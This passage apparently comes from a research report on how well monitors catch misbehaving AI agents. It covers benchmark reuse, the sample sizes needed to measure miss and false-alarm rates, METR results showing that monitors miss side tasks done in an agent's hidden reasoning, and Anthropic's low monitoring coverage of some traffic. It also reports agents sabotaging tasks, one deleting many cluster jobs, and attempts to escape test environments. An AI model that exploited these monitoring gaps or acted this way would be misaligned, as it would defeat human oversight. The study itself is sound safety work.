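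Companies withhold details for a related reason. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic left specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of the report to keep them out of search engines and training data. A model that learned these weaknesses in training could exploit them. Secrecy protects the monitor, but it also means outside researchers can't design tests around weaknesses they don't know about.

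### Reused transcripts and models

Because so little data is available, researchers reuse the same material. Martin and Roger took their agent transcripts from Storf and colleagues. The prototype that tested transfer from sabotage to reward hacking had used three of the same ControlArena environments. Griffin and colleagues, some of whom had helped to develop ControlArena, used one of those three, Infrastructure-as-Code, with new attacks. The studies by Yang, Martin, Jiang and Wong and their colleagues used Qwen3 models as the monitor or the agent.

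Reusing a benchmark makes results easier to compare, but one flaw in it can affect several results. For example, if saboteurs in BashBench delete files much more often than honest agents do, monitors that flag deletion will have an advantage in every study that tests on BashBench.

If k studies are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

effective number of studies = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

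If four studies have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they provide as much information as 1.6 independent studies. Nobody has measured the correlation between these studies, but it is probably lower for those that share only an environment and higher for those that share transcripts. A new study would add more if it used a different agent, different tasks and a different way of inducing misbehaviour, but such studies are the most expensive to run.

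### How little a good prompt leaves to gain

Training can't much improve a monitor that already catches nearly everything. On BashBench, for example, tuning could have raised Kimi K2.6's partial AUROC by at most 0.023. In the lie-detection study, Qwen3-235B had about as little room to improve when it was prompted but not trained.

Small gains also take many transcripts to detect. Suppose researchers test an untrained monitor on one set of attacks and a trained one on another, and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. With miss rates of p₁ and p₂, each set needs about

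n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The weakest attacks in the experiment by Griffin and colleagues had a miss rate of at most 0.5%. If training halved a 0.5% miss rate, researchers would need about 9,400 attacks per monitor to detect the change. They would need only about 190 with the attacks from method B, which had a miss rate of 20.8%. Running both monitors on the same attacks can reduce these numbers, but the weakest attacks would still require a much larger sample. Using attacks that are harder to catch makes a study of training feasible, but researchers then have to argue that those attacks resemble real misbehaviour.

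METR's January 2026 experiment gives a better idea of what strong prompted monitors miss. It used only prompted monitors, and combined six ordinary software tasks with nine side tasks, ranging from copying a line of text to solving a difficult puzzle. For each pair of agent and monitor, METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, and counted how often the agent completed the side task without being flagged.

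Monitors often noticed the side task but found an innocent explanation for it. GPT-4o, for example, saw an agent run a tool that searches a computer for security holes, and reasoned that this might help the agent with its assigned task. Training could plausibly help, since it made Martin and Roger's monitor more likely to treat a side task it had noticed as suspicious.

A stronger monitor makes fewer such mistakes. As a monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly all the clearer and longer side tasks. Most of its failures were runs where the agent did the work in its hidden reasoning and then only had to write a short answer in a notes file. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably recognise all of these. More labelled examples can't help when the transcript lacks the evidence, but letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning can. When GPT-5 was the agent, monitors caught an average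 of 80% of its successful side tasks if they could read its reasoning and 52% if they couldn't.

METR (2025) had earlier aimed to find scaling laws for monitors, which would predict how well monitors work from measurable properties of the models. The January experiment, a first attempt, used each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model can complete about half the time. When monitors couldn't read the agent's reasoning, agents with a long time horizon relative to the monitor's were more likely to go unnoticed. If this held more widely, developers could estimate how well an existing monitor would do against a new agent before seeing that agent misbehave. They could also compare the benefits of fine-tuning a monitor and switching to a more capable model.

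METR describes the results as early. The tasks were few and similar, and METR had put little effort into improving the agents' or monitors' prompts. Most agents hardly tried to disguise their actions in clever ways. Setting the thresholds also required innocent runs from the agent being monitored, so a developer would have to collect new runs for each new agent.

### How many transcripts a reliable test needs

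Imagine that a trained monitor catches all 30 attacks of a kind it has never seen. If its true miss rate is m and the attacks are independent, the probability of no misses is (1 − m)³⁰. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that probability 5%:

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A monitor that catches all 30 attacks in a test could still miss nearly one in ten overall. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% would take about 300 attacks with none missed.

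Assuming that transcripts are independent overstates a test's precision, because several transcripts usually come from the same task. Method C had a miss rate of 23.0% on 100 transcripts, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.8% to 36.8%, which is about as wide as 40 independent transcripts would give. Running the same tasks more often is an easy way to enlarge the sample, but it adds less information than running new tasks.

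A confidence interval also applies only to the kind of attack tested. In the software development setting, the simplest prompt produced roughly 125 successful attacks, and the monitor missed none. Griffin and colleagues give an interval of 0% to 0%, because their method resamples the observed results, which include no misses. The calculation above gives an upper limit of about 2.4%. When the attacks in this setting came from method C, the same monitor missed 16.2%, well above both upper limits.

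False alarm rates need even more data, since a usable monitor rarely raises one. If the true rate is f and researchers test n independent harmless transcripts, the standard error as a share of the rate is

relative standard error = √((1 − f) / (f × n))

For a rate of 0.1% and a relative standard error of 30%, this gives

n = 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.3²) ≈ 11,100

The monitor should raise about 11 false alarms on these transcripts. The estimated false-alarm rate would still be rough, with a 95% interval (about two standard errors on either side) of roughly 0.04% to 0.16%.

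The test set of Storf and colleagues is large for this field, but it has only 3,750 harmless transcripts, 750 in each environment. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise, on average, fewer than four false alarms in the whole set and fewer than one in each environment. Measuring a 5% rate to a given relative precision takes about 210 harmless transcripts, compared with 11,100 for a 0.1% rate. Thresholds like METR's are therefore practical for research, even though a company with millions of transcripts would need a much lower rate.

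Each new environment needs its own sample of harmless transcripts, since a monitor that rarely raises false alarms on web applications may raise them constantly on server administration. AI companies could collect thousands of these transcripts from ordinary use, but outside researchers have to pay for each run.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

AI companies' own monitors could provide some of the missing evidence. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about how they monitor the agents they use internally. This monitoring is offline, meaning the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. People then review what it flags.

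GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring system works. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, the monitor may share their blind spots and still miss most of the rest.

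The probability that someone at the company recognises an attack is a product of four rates:

P(recognised) = share monitored × share flagged × share surviving the filter × share recognised by reviewers

GovAI recommends that companies publish three figures that would fill in this formula: the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. It also asks them to report the delay between an attack and its detection, and to make sure that synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

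Anthropic has since published more about the first rate. The blog's summary of its August 2026 report gives these figures for internal use:

| Traffic | Model used as the monitor | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Opus 4.6, reading only the output | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, reading only the output | 5% |
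| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Opus 4.8, reading the prompt too | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, reading the prompt too | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8, reading the prompt too | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see. If the company monitors 25% of the traffic, it recognises about 14% of attacks. If it monitors 0.2%, it recognises about 0.1%, and even a perfect monitor would hardly raise that figure. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic monitored at the 0.2% rate. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic says it has expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, so the shares in the table may be out of date.

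Coverage also affects how much training data a company can collect. The blog describes an incident in which an agent outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this, so the incident didn't produce a reliable label. From the traffic it monitors, Anthropic's system sends about 50 transcripts a week to human reviewers, or some 2,600 a year. The existing monitors flagged all of these, so a new monitor trained on them would learn little about what the old ones miss.

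Anthropic said an incident in April 2026 went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began the review that uncovered it two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Most of the deployed monitors appear to be prompted. The former OpenAI monitor that Griffin and colleagues tested was. OpenAI has since added monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. It describes this system as parallel to its internal one, which suggests but doesn't prove that the monitor is prompted. Anthropic's offline monitors are general Claude models, so they are probably prompted too. In August, Anthropic also built new classifiers that block attempts to escape a test environment, and adapted one for use during training so that the agent has no incentive to evade it. In its post, Anthropic doesn't say whether these classifiers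 are prompted or fine-tuned.

Outside experts have had some access to companies' monitoring systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, run with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Companies are also publishing more of their own tests. GovAI knew of only two companies that had released information about offline monitoring, but Griffin and colleagues note that Google DeepMind now also reports tests with synthetic attacks.

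Even if the companies followed all of GovAI's recommendations, their reports would describe how well a monitoring system works as a whole, but not what training contributed. To show that, a company that fine-tunes its monitor would also have to publish the original model's results on the same attacks and say which kinds of misbehaviour it had left out of the training data.
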